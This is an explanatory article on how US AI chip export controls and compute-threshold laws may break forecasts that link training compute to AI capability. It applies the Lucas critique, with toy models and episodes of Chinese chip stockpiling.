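# The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and induced innovation as explanations of how regulation changes the link between AI compute and capability

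## Compute forecasts and the rules that now act on them

A compute-capability forecast predicts what AI models will be able to do from the amount of calculation, or compute, their developers will put into them. Forecasters use compute because it is far easier to measure than ability, and because models built with more of it have mostly been more capable. Governments have based policy on the same link. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of powerful AI chips to China, and since 2023 authorities in the US and Europe have attached legal duties to the largest training runs. A forecast that fits the years before these rules may fail under them. The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and induced innovation are three separate explanations from economics for why, each based on different behaviour and calling for different corrections to the forecast.

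### From operations to ability

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed, measured in operations per second, has nearly the same abbreviation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's speed the speedometer reading. Export controls mostly limit chip speed, while training thresholds apply to total operations.

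A developer trains a language model by feeding it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Published totals are less exact than this calculation suggests, because most cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on general text. They omit trial runs and the later fine-tuning that fits a model to particular tasks.

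A scaling law is a formula that relates the compute used in a training run to the model's loss, which measures its errors when it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, because more compute allows a larger model, more training text or both. Ability at real tasks improves less smoothly. During the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a jump even when a finer measure would show gradual improvement.

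The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that larger training runs still produce better models, but that a growing share of the improvement comes after the initial training, for instance when developers let a model compute for longer before it answers. Training compute is therefore still a useful guide to capability, but a weaker one than when GPT-3 was released.

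### Effective compute and a toy forecast

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. If developers can reach last year's level with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year.

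*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released about four years apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates their training compute at $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a roughly 10,000-fold rise. Efficiency gains of a factor of three a year over four years multiply that by about 80. GPT-4 therefore used about a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and nearly a third of the rise, on a logarithmic scale, came from efficiency gains.

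A toy forecast shows how such quantities turn into a prediction. All of its figures are invented:

$$S = 100 + 15 \cdot \log_{10}\left(\frac{A \cdot F}{10^{25}}\right)$$

Here $S$ is a model's score on an imaginary capability index, $F$ is its reported training compute in FLOP, and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1 in the base year and triples each year. (Tripling is close to measured rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, cites a halving of required compute every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023.) A developer that uses $10^{25}$ FLOP in the base year gets a score of 100. Ten times the compute adds $15 \cdot \log_{10}(10) = 15$ points, and a year of efficiency gains adds $15 \cdot \log_{10}(3) \approx 7$. If the developer uses $10^{26}$ FLOP one year later, the forecast is about 122.

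The formula has no term for the compute that a model uses while it answers. It also applies one efficiency multiplier to every model, although a new method may help a large model more than a small one. Cunningham and colleagues mention this complication but set it aside in their simplest measure.

Suppose a chip ban halves the compute a developer can get. Most people would halve $F$ and leave everything else alone. The score then drops by 4.5 points, equal to between seven and eight months of efficiency gains. A cut of nine-tenths lowers the score by 15 points, or a little over two years of gains. These answers are right only if $A$ keeps tripling at its old pace, the 15 does not change, $F$ still stands for the same thing, and nobody changed their plans before the ban.

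### Laboratory curves and industry patterns

The slope in such a formula can come from a controlled experiment. A single lab fixes the model design, the data and the training procedure, then trains models of increasing size and measures the loss of each. The resulting curve is a technical fact about that recipe. If a government took away half of the lab's chips, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with the same recipe would still end at the same loss.

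Forecasts of real-world ability usually rest on a looser pattern across the models that many companies have released. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability $C$ for each model and a difficulty $D$ for each benchmark. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in $C - D$, reaching 50% when the two are equal. At the frontier, $C$ rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend in a straight line adds three more increases of that size by October 2028.

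This fit does not include compute. Its yearly slope combines the effects of everything that changed between years, including chips, budgets and methods, and Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend. A forecaster can instead relate the capability numbers to training compute, which gives a slope like the toy forecast's 15, but that slope still comes from released models.

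A record of this kind reflects companies' decisions about whether to train a model, which skills to favour, how much compute to keep back for later stages, and whether to release the result. Some of these choices show up in the data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall capability score, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark with images, where Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

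A slope estimated from such a record holds as long as companies keep making decisions in much the same way, and policy can change how they decide. The laboratory curve is more reliable, but even a perfect one gives only the loss at a given $F$. A forecaster still has to guess which $F$ companies will choose, which depends on people and rules.

### Rules that make compute scarce

An export control requires a licence to sell or provide certain chips or computing services abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these rules. On 7 October 2022 it issued the first ones aimed at AI chips for China. They covered any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress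 Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of exactly 4,800.

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, responded by redesigning its chips to fit the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rules in October 2023, effective 17 November, and the new rules blocked the redesigned chips too.

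Policy has both tightened and loosened since then. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have covered the weights (the trained parameters) of some models. In May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Nvidia had built the H20 chip for China within the limits, but disclosed in April 2025 that the government now required a licence to sell it there. In July, Nvidia disclosed that the government had promised to grant such licences. In December, the government agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25% fee.

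The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) codified the H200 decision in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences to export such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

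Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the H200 decision shrank the gap between the fastest Nvidia chip in the United States and the fastest one allowed for export from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Dividing $F$ by either number would be a mistake, because the ratios compare single chips and a developer can link up more of the weaker ones.

Developers can also rent chips. Chinese companies trained models on advanced US chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which the rules on physical shipments did not cover. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The rule's text, quoted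 in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), names the training of advanced models as the target.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because buyers there might pass them on, though US-owned customers in those countries are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the 2025 worldwide scheme. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*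 (2026) adds that the new restrictions do not cover systems for online retailers and social media companies.

Twelve million TPP corresponds to $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ 16-bit operations a second, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP each. At 40% of their top speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, those chips would perform a little under $10^{25}$ FLOP in a year. A Chinese company can still rent that much from a single site without triggering the new licence requirement for data centres, but it can't rent enough to train a frontier model in a few months.

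BIS issued the rule without the usual notice-and-comment period, so companies had no formal warning, though Morrison Foerster writes that lawyers and industry had generally anticipated some of its provisions. The worldwide scheme, by contrast, was published in full and gave companies months of warning, but was then not enforced. A policy's publication date alone is therefore not a reliable guide to what companies knew and when.

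### Rules that attach duties to compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. The first came in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's governor vetoed a first bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires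 developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

Lawmakers chose compute because they wanted to single out dangerous models and could not measure danger directly. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, an inspector can in principle check it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a first filter, followed by closer examination, because compute is an imprecise guide to harm. There is also no agreed way to count compute. The EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, both of which most published estimates leave out. Regulators also rely on the figures developers report, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had not set up any independent technical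 means of verifying them. The $F$ in a forecast is therefore often a figure supplied by a company with a legal interest in it.

The capability that corresponds to a fixed compute threshold also changes over time, even if every developer ignores the threshold. In the toy forecast, a score of 100 takes $10^{25}$ FLOP in the base year, which is the EU's threshold, but a year later it takes only $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below it.

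### Scarcity and paperwork

The two kinds of rule act on different parts of a developer's budget. Write the cost of a training run as

$$\text{cost} = p \cdot F + D \quad \text{if } F > T, \qquad \text{cost} = p \cdot F \quad \text{otherwise,}$$

where $p$ is the price of an operation, $T$ is the legal threshold and $D$ is the cost of the duties above it. An export control raises $p$ for the companies it targets, or puts a ceiling on the $F$ they can reach at any price. It bears on every run they plan, and it gives them a reason to economise on every operation. A threshold leaves $p$ alone. A company above it may use as many chips as it can pay for, provided that it also does the paperwork.

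In the toy forecast, a developer that had planned to use $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could stay under the EU's threshold by giving up 0.6 points. One that had planned to use $10^{27}$ would have to give up 30 points, and will almost certainly accept the duties instead. Thresholds should therefore distort the choices of developers near them but have little effect on the frontier, unless the duties are much heavier than those now in force.

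Chip controls also have numerical thresholds, such as 4,800 or 12 million TPP, and sellers can adjust to those too. But a seller who exceeds one needs permission that the government may refuse, while a model developer who exceeds a training threshold doesn't need permission.

Early reports on the November rule suggest that compute has become scarce for the companies it targets. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, may have to move its next flagship model into 2027. The evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect. One of them also attributed part of Z.AI's delay to US companies' growing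 success in blocking distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. For everyone else, compute may even have become easier to get. The Business Times cites an index on which the hourly rent of a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, fell 7% between the end of October and late November. Because the scarcity is limited to particular companies, a forecast for China's best model can change without changing the forecast for the world's best model.

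Each of the three mechanisms undermines a different assumption behind simply lowering $F$ and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged. Under the Lucas critique, developers act on the rules they expect, so a pattern from one policy period, such as the slope of 15 or the usual growth of $F$, can shift when the policy changes. Under Goodhart's law, developers adjust the quantity that a rule attaches consequences to, so reported training compute no longer tracks capability as it did before. Under induced innovation, scarce compute leads developers to invent techniques that save it, so $A$ grows faster than it would if chips were plentiful.

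## The Lucas critique and behaviour that changes in anticipation of a rule

The growth rate and the slope in a compute-capability forecast reflect decisions that companies made under particular rules, and may not hold under different ones. Macroeconomists had the same problem in the 1970s, when they used equations fitted to postwar data to predict the effects of new government policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that these predictions gave a government no useful information about its choices, however well the equations had fitted past data. What people buy, produce or invest depends on the policy they expect. When the policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the coefficients of equations fitted to those decisions.

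### Coefficients that depend on the policy rule

Lucas started from the standard method of the time. Let $y_t$ stand for the state of the economy in year $t$ (output, prices and so on) and $x_t$ for the government's actions, such as tax rates. The economist estimates an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of fitted coefficients and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. To compare two policies, the economist puts two different paths of $x$ into the equation and keeps $\theta$ the same. Someone who halves $F$ in the toy forecast and leaves the slope at 15 is doing the same thing.

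Lucas proposed to describe policy as a rule instead of a list of actions. The rule is $x_t = g(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$, where $\lambda$ describes how the government responds to events and $\eta_t$ covers its random departures from the rule. The economy then follows

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

The only new element is that $\theta$ is now a function of $\lambda$. A change in the rule therefore changes how everyone else behaves as well as what the government does, but the old method captures only the change in the government's actions.

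In one of Lucas's examples, a consumer learns that their income will be higher from now on, so they can raise their spending at once. An equation fitted to their past behaviour was accurate before this news, but it predicts a slow rise, because in the past they had to wait and see whether each increase would last.

Lucas exempted most short-term forecasting from his criticism. Forecasters constantly re-estimated their equations, and if their predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered the next one. This works while $\theta$ drifts slowly, but a good record of forecasting a few quarters ahead is no evidence that the same equations can compare policies. Some announcements make $\theta$ jump immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people keep up their spending and save less, so the usual relation between income and spending fails in the first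 quarter.

### The Phillips curve

*Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) gives the Phillips curve as the classic example. The curve is a relation fitted to postwar data, in which years of higher inflation had lower unemployment. Many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas's version replaces unemployment with output, which rises when unemployment falls.

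Imagine suppliers in many separate markets. Each one sees the price in its own market, $P_{it}$ (in logarithms), which is the sum of the general price level $P_t$ and a local part. A supplier wants to produce more when its own price is high compared with the general level, but it cannot observe the general level directly. It has to make a guess, which is a weighted average of the price it sees and the general level it expected beforehand, $\bar{P}_t$:

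$$\text{guess} = (1-w)P_{it} + w\bar{P}_t, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of local prices and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of surprises in the general level. If most price movements are local, $w$ is close to 1, and a supplier treats a high price as good news about its own market.

Suppose that each supplier raises output by $\beta$ times the gap between its own price and its guess. That gap equals $w(P_{it} - \bar{P}_t)$. Averaged over all markets, the local parts cancel, and total output is

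$$y_t = y^* + w\beta\,(P_t - \bar{P}_t)$$

where $y^*$ is its normal level. Only surprises matter. Now let prices rise by $\pi$ a year on average, so that people expect $\bar{P}_t = P_{t-1} + \pi$. Writing $\Delta P_t$ for actual inflation gives

$$y_t = y^* + w\beta\,\Delta P_t - w\beta\,\pi$$

While $\pi$ is constant, a plot of output against inflation is a straight line with slope $w\beta$. Say the slope is 0.5 and average inflation is 2%. Output is then normal in a year with 2% inflation and 1% above normal in a year with 4%. A government that wants the extra 1% permanently might aim for 4% inflation every year. But once suppliers learn to expect 4%, the last term goes from −1 to −2 and output falls back to normal, while inflation stays at 4%.

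The slope can change too. If a new policy makes the general price level less predictable, $\sigma^2$ rises and $w$ falls, because suppliers attribute more of any price increase to inflation. If $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ start out equal, tripling $\sigma^2$ cuts $w$ from a half to a quarter, which halves the slope.

More elaborate statistics do not solve the problem. In a second version of Lucas's model, inflation carries over from one year to the next, and an economist who adds up the effects of current and past inflation finds a "long-run" trade-off greater than zero. This number cannot be used to predict the effect of a policy of permanently higher inflation in the model either.

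### What Lucas treated as fixed

The slope $w\beta$ is a reduced-form relation, meaning a statistical pattern between observed quantities, estimated without modelling the decisions behind it. It combines $\pi$ and $\sigma^2$, which the government's policy determines, with $\beta$ and $\tau^2$. The response $\beta$ depends on whether producers can store their goods and on how willing people are to work more this year and less next year. Lucas expected $\beta$ to be fairly stable over time, and saw no reason for $\tau^2$ to vary with policies that raise or lower total demand. Quantities like these, which stay the same when policy changes, are called structural parameters, and Lucas attributed them to people's preferences and to technology.

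Lucas suggested in a footnote that technical change makes some coefficients drift at random. His argument requires only that this drift is not a response to policy. Induced innovation drops that assumption, so it needs separate treatment.

Calling a parameter a preference or a technical fact does not guarantee that it is stable. Sergi recounts in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* that economists split over this in the 1980s. One school assumed that any model built from individual preferences and technology was safe from the critique, while Keynesian economists wanted to test each relation statistically. Lucas himself had written with Thomas Sargent in 1979 that whether a model is structural is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question.

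### How an AI developer divides its chips

For an AI developer, $\lambda$ is the rule on which chips it may buy or rent, together with the likelihood that the rule will tighten. The developer divides its chips' time between experiments, the main training run, post-training (the fine-tuning that follows the main run) and serving users, and decides when to buy more chips. Each of these choices depends on how many chips it expects to be able to get later.

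If supply is secure, a developer has reason to buy chips only when it needs them, because next year's will be better for the same money. It can also run risky experiments and repeat a training run that fails. If it expects a shortage, it has reasons to buy early, reserve its best chips for training and bring forward its largest run.

The compute that goes into a final training run can be written as

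$$F = s \cdot K$$

where $K$ is the number of operations that the developer's chips can perform in a year and $s$ is the share it gives to that run. A forecaster who extrapolates the growth of $F$ assumes that $s$ stays constant and $K$ keeps growing at its usual rate. But a developer that loses a third of its chips can keep $F$ unchanged by raising $s$ from 20% to 30%. Its users or its researchers then get less compute. The forecast would miss this at first, and might miss it for some time if the main result is fewer experiments and slower improvement in methods.

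The slope of 15 can also change without anyone inventing anything. A developer with plenty of chips may train and release several models of mixed quality. One with only enough chips for a single large run will probably choose its most promising design. Its released models would look better for their compute only because it had dropped the weaker candidates.

The speed of a given chip and the loss curve of a fixed recipe are good candidates for structural parameters. How much a developer values better models relative to more users might be another, although a company could change its strategy. The growth of $F$, the share $s$ and the slope across released models are reduced-form relations.

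### A two-period example

Suppose a developer bought 5,000 chips last year and plans to buy 10,000 this year and 20,000 next year, for a total of 35,000. Then it hears that the government may ban sales starting next year, and it puts the probability of a ban at $q$.

Buying a chip a year early costs an extra \$2,000, mainly because later chips will be better. If the ban comes, the developer will be short of chips, and the shortage hurts more the larger it is. Assume that when it is short by $n$ chips, one more chip is worth $n$ dollars above its price. Early purchases then pay as long as $q \cdot n$ is greater than \$2,000, so the developer keeps buying until the shortage it would face has shrunk to

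$$n = \frac{2{,}000}{q}$$

At a probability of 10%, the acceptable shortage is 20,000 chips, the full amount it planned to buy next year, so it buys nothing early. The acceptable shortage falls to 10,000 chips at 20% and 4,000 at 50%. The last column of the table below uses the toy forecast, with training compute proportional to the stock of chips.

| Probability of a ban | Chips bought this year | Chips bought next year without a ban | Stock next year with a ban | Points lost next year through the ban |
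|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 10,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 4,000 | 31,000 | 0.8 |

In the 20% case, a forecaster who doesn't know about the rumour sees purchases rise from 5,000 to 20,000 and expects 80,000 next year. The true figure will be 10,000 or zero. Another forecaster ignores the recent jump and relies on the older trend. When the ban comes, they assume the developer has 15,000 chips and predict a loss of 5.5 points, more than twice the real one. The same change in behaviour makes the first forecast of purchases far too high and the second forecast of capability too low.

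An expected ban affects the figures even if it never comes. In that case, the developer buys half as many chips next year as it had originally planned, which looks like weakening demand even though its stock of chips is exactly on plan. If the ban does come, its effect grows over time, so anyone who judged it by its first year would underestimate it. A year later, the developer still has 25,000 chips instead of the 75,000 it would normally have had, which leaves it 7.2 points lower than it would have been.

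Lucas made a similar calculation for an investment tax credit, which reduces a company's taxes when it buys equipment. Companies that think a credit is temporary hurry to use it. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, a frequent but short-lived credit had about seven times the effect of one that companies considered permanent. For a credit that was absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5. Lucas assumed that companies can adjust within a year, and slower adjustment would probably make these ratios smaller. An expected ban works in the same way as an expiring credit, since both give companies a reason to buy now rather than later.

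### Purchases before the chip controls

Fear of a ban and ordinary growth both lead companies to buy more chips, so a large order alone is weak evidence that a company expects a ban. A fall in purchases after a ban doesn't show this either, because the ban would reduce purchases whether or not companies had anticipated it. The evidence is stronger when buyers ask for delivery before a likely deadline, or order far more chips than they usually use in the time available.

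**High-Flyer's A100 chips, 2020–2022.** The best-known stockpile belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022 and had spent 1.2 billion yuan, about \$180 million, on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many chips. NSDPI (2025), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, dates the purchase to 2020, two years before the first US export controls on AI chips.

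High-Flyer bought these chips for its ordinary business, which used AI to trade. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a steady increase from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, and said that the firm wanted to run larger experiments and find a way to describe the whole financial market. A stock of chips reduces the effect of a later ban whether or not its owner expected the ban. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, suggests that access to so much compute before the controls may have helped DeepSeek to develop its efficient methods.

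The October 2022 controls barred Nvidia from selling the A100 to China, so it sold a version there with slower connections between chips, the A800. Inquirer's *China's internet giants order \$5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) relays an August 2023 Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, for \$1 billion. DatacenterDynamics adds that they had ordered another \$4 billion of chips for 2024 and were stockpiling because they feared new restrictions. Fortune (2023) also mentioned this fear.

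The fear was justified, since the government banned the A800 in October. But Nvidia explained the orders differently. *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) reports the company's statement that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead. These companies also needed chips for large language models, an industry-wide priority by then. Four-fifths of the money was for chips due in 2024, which would arrive too late if the ban came in 2023. The buyers may have expected a later ban, or wanted a place in the queue. The 2023 orders are consistent with buyers anticipating a ban, but growth in demand could explain most of them.

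Whatever their motive, the companies had not bought enough chips to stop worrying about supply. In November 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Tencent's president said the company would have to look for Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers package together with the processor. According to RAND, reports that the United States planned to ban sales of this memory to China appeared in July 2024, and the ban followed in December. In between, Chinese buyers built up a stock that was probably large enough to supply domestic chip production "for a while". The timing suggests that they acted in anticipation of the ban, because they had a specific public warning and five months to respond. The size of the effect is much less clear, because RAND gives no quantities and China's chipmakers would have wanted more memory in 2024 even without the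 news.

The strongest case is the rush to order the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a ban since 2024, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. In early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered by the end of May if possible. One source put these rush orders at more than \$12 billion. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth by the time the US government imposed a licence requirement in April.

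An executive at a Chinese technology company said that the whole industry had expected the restriction and that every major company had been stockpiling. A supplier who met ByteDance and Alibaba afterwards found them "very calm" and still committed to their plans for new data centres. The developer in the example would behave this way if it had thought a ban quite likely.

Demand was rising too. DeepSeek's success early that year had set off a rush for computing power in China, and in February Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to WeChat, its messaging app. At the normal rate, the companies would have received a little over 400,000 of the year's chips between January and May. The other 600,000 or so, worth about \$7 billion, are a rough estimate of the early buying. New demand may account for some of them, but it doesn't explain why the companies wanted a year's worth of chips by May.

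The H20 also shows why a stock of chips does not translate directly into $F$. According to KrASIA, it has about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth of its capability for running finished models for users. An engineer in Hong Kong said that many large Chinese models still relied on H100s and H800s that companies had bought earlier. H20s could therefore raise training compute only indirectly, by taking over the work of serving users and freeing the older chips for training.

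The November 2026 rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad was partly expected. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that called it "long-awaited", but Morrison Foerster notes that it also included changes the industry had not generally anticipated. These sources are evidence of what people expected, but they don't show what companies bought.

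Buyers also had less to gain from acting early than in the earlier episodes. A company can stockpile H20s but not rented computing time. It can only bring training runs forward or sign longer leases, and a lease is of little use if the data centre then needs a licence to serve the company. Reports that Moonshot AI and Z.AI expect delays to their next models are consistent with this. Early buying is therefore likely to be greater before a ban on chips than before a ban on renting them.

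Of the five episodes, only the H20 orders had a clear motive and involved a large sum. The memory purchases had a clear trigger, but their size is unknown. The 2023 orders have two plausible explanations, and High-Flyer's purchase was not made in anticipation of a rule.

### The Keynesian reply

Economists whose models Lucas had attacked mostly accepted his logic but doubted that it mattered much. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea back to the 1930s. Jacob Marschak, one of the earlier economists who knew about it, thought that few policies would change the structure of the economy.

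The dispute centred on what had gone wrong in the 1970s. American inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment rose to about 9% soon afterwards, a combination that the old Phillips curve did not allow. According to Lucas, the government had tried to exploit the curve and people had adjusted their expectations. Alan Blinder instead blamed bad luck with oil and food prices. He found no sign that the coefficients had shifted as Lucas predicted, and argued that a Phillips curve that included oil prices fitted the data well. Lawrence Klein reported that inflation and unemployment rose together in his own model when he introduced a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein simulated six major shocks and found that the energy crisis had contributed most to both inflation and unemployment.

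Evidence from the next big change in policy was mixed. In 1979 the US Federal Reserve began a severe campaign against inflation. According to Sergi, Olivier Blanchard tested two traditional relations on data from before and after the change, and found that the Phillips curve had stayed stable but the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates had not.

A growing share of improvement comes after initial training, which would weaken the link between training compute and capability even if no government had restricted chips. A break in a compute trend after October 2022 is therefore not enough to show that expectations about policy caused it, just as the failure of the Phillips curve was not enough in 1975.

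### Why a fitted relation can look stable

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how visible the problem would be if Lucas were right. He simulated economies in which people looked ahead, knew the central bank's rule for setting interest rates and recognised immediately when it changed. Each simulation covered 30 years under one rule and 30 under another.

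Rudebusch based the rules on estimates of how the Federal Reserve changed its behaviour around 1980. In one pair of estimates, it raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in the earlier period and by 1.53 points in the later one. He increased both numbers by about 30%, because the earlier rule would otherwise have made the simulated economy unstable. He then fitted equations without expectations, the kind Lucas had warned against, and tested whether their coefficients differed between the two halves.

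When nothing has changed, the test still detects a difference about 5% of the time. In the simulations with forward-looking people and a real change of rule, its median detection rate was 6%, and the rate was no higher than 16% for any combination of model and rules. The coefficients moved, but too little to matter much economically. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

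A first-order approximation makes the reason clearer:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \theta'(\lambda)\cdot\Delta\lambda$$

The change in the fitted coefficients depends on the size of the policy change, $\Delta\lambda$, and on how strongly the coefficients respond to policy, $\theta'(\lambda)$. Rudebusch thought the Federal Reserve's policy had changed substantially and that the coefficients stayed stable because they responded weakly. He also warned that equations that had held through past changes might fail under a policy outside historical experience.

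Others have disputed this reassurance. According to Sergi, Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico argued in 2010 that standard stability tests go wrong because the size of random shocks also differs between periods. After allowing for this, they found that the critique did apply to traditional models. Rudebusch, however, points out that some models built on preferences and technology specifically to answer Lucas have also failed stability tests.

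### Are chip controls a large enough change?

The answer differs from one control to the next. The October 2022 rules changed less than they appeared to, because the A800 and H800 were close substitutes for the banned chips. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while companies could buy these substitutes legally. American officials knew by December 2022 that the rules were not working as intended, but did not fix them until October 2023. A forecast that ignored the 2022 controls would have been only slightly wrong in their first year.

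The October 2023 rules, by contrast, left the H20 as Nvidia's main legal chip for China. RAND puts the H100's computational performance at 6.7 times the H20's. This gap can't be measured in the same units as a change to an interest-rate rule, but it is a large change for a Chinese developer. No such controls existed before October 2022, so trends fitted to earlier data don't reflect their effects, and Rudebusch's warning applies.

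The second factor, the strength of the response, depends on what someone is forecasting. Purchases respond strongly, as the H20 orders show. Capability responds much less, because it rises with the logarithm of compute. In the two-period example, a 20% chance of a ban doubles this year's purchases, but the extra chips add only 3.3 points to the capability index if the ban comes, equivalent to between five and six months of efficiency gains. The critique is therefore a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates chip sales or a Chinese developer's training compute, but a moderate one for anyone forecasting what the resulting models can do over the next year or so.

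It matters even less for the best models in the world. Developers in the United States can buy chips without a licence, so export controls on China do little to change what they expect. Training thresholds do not limit their supply of chips either.

Policy towards China has also changed direction several times, as it did over H20 sales in 2025. Rudebusch discusses an argument by the economist Christopher Sims that if people already know policy switches between several possible rules, each switch is within the range they had allowed for and need not change their behaviour much. Chinese companies may now routinely keep a reserve of chips, in which case data from 2024 onwards already includes some of the effect. The biggest change in behaviour would then have come when they first realised that the United States was serious about restricting chips.

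Lucas thought economists could predict how people respond to a rule that the government has explained and everyone understands. When a government instead makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn about the policy gradually and in different ways, so their response is unpredictable. Chip controls since 2022 are closer to the second case. The critique therefore gives good reason to distrust the old trend under these controls, but it does not provide a new one.

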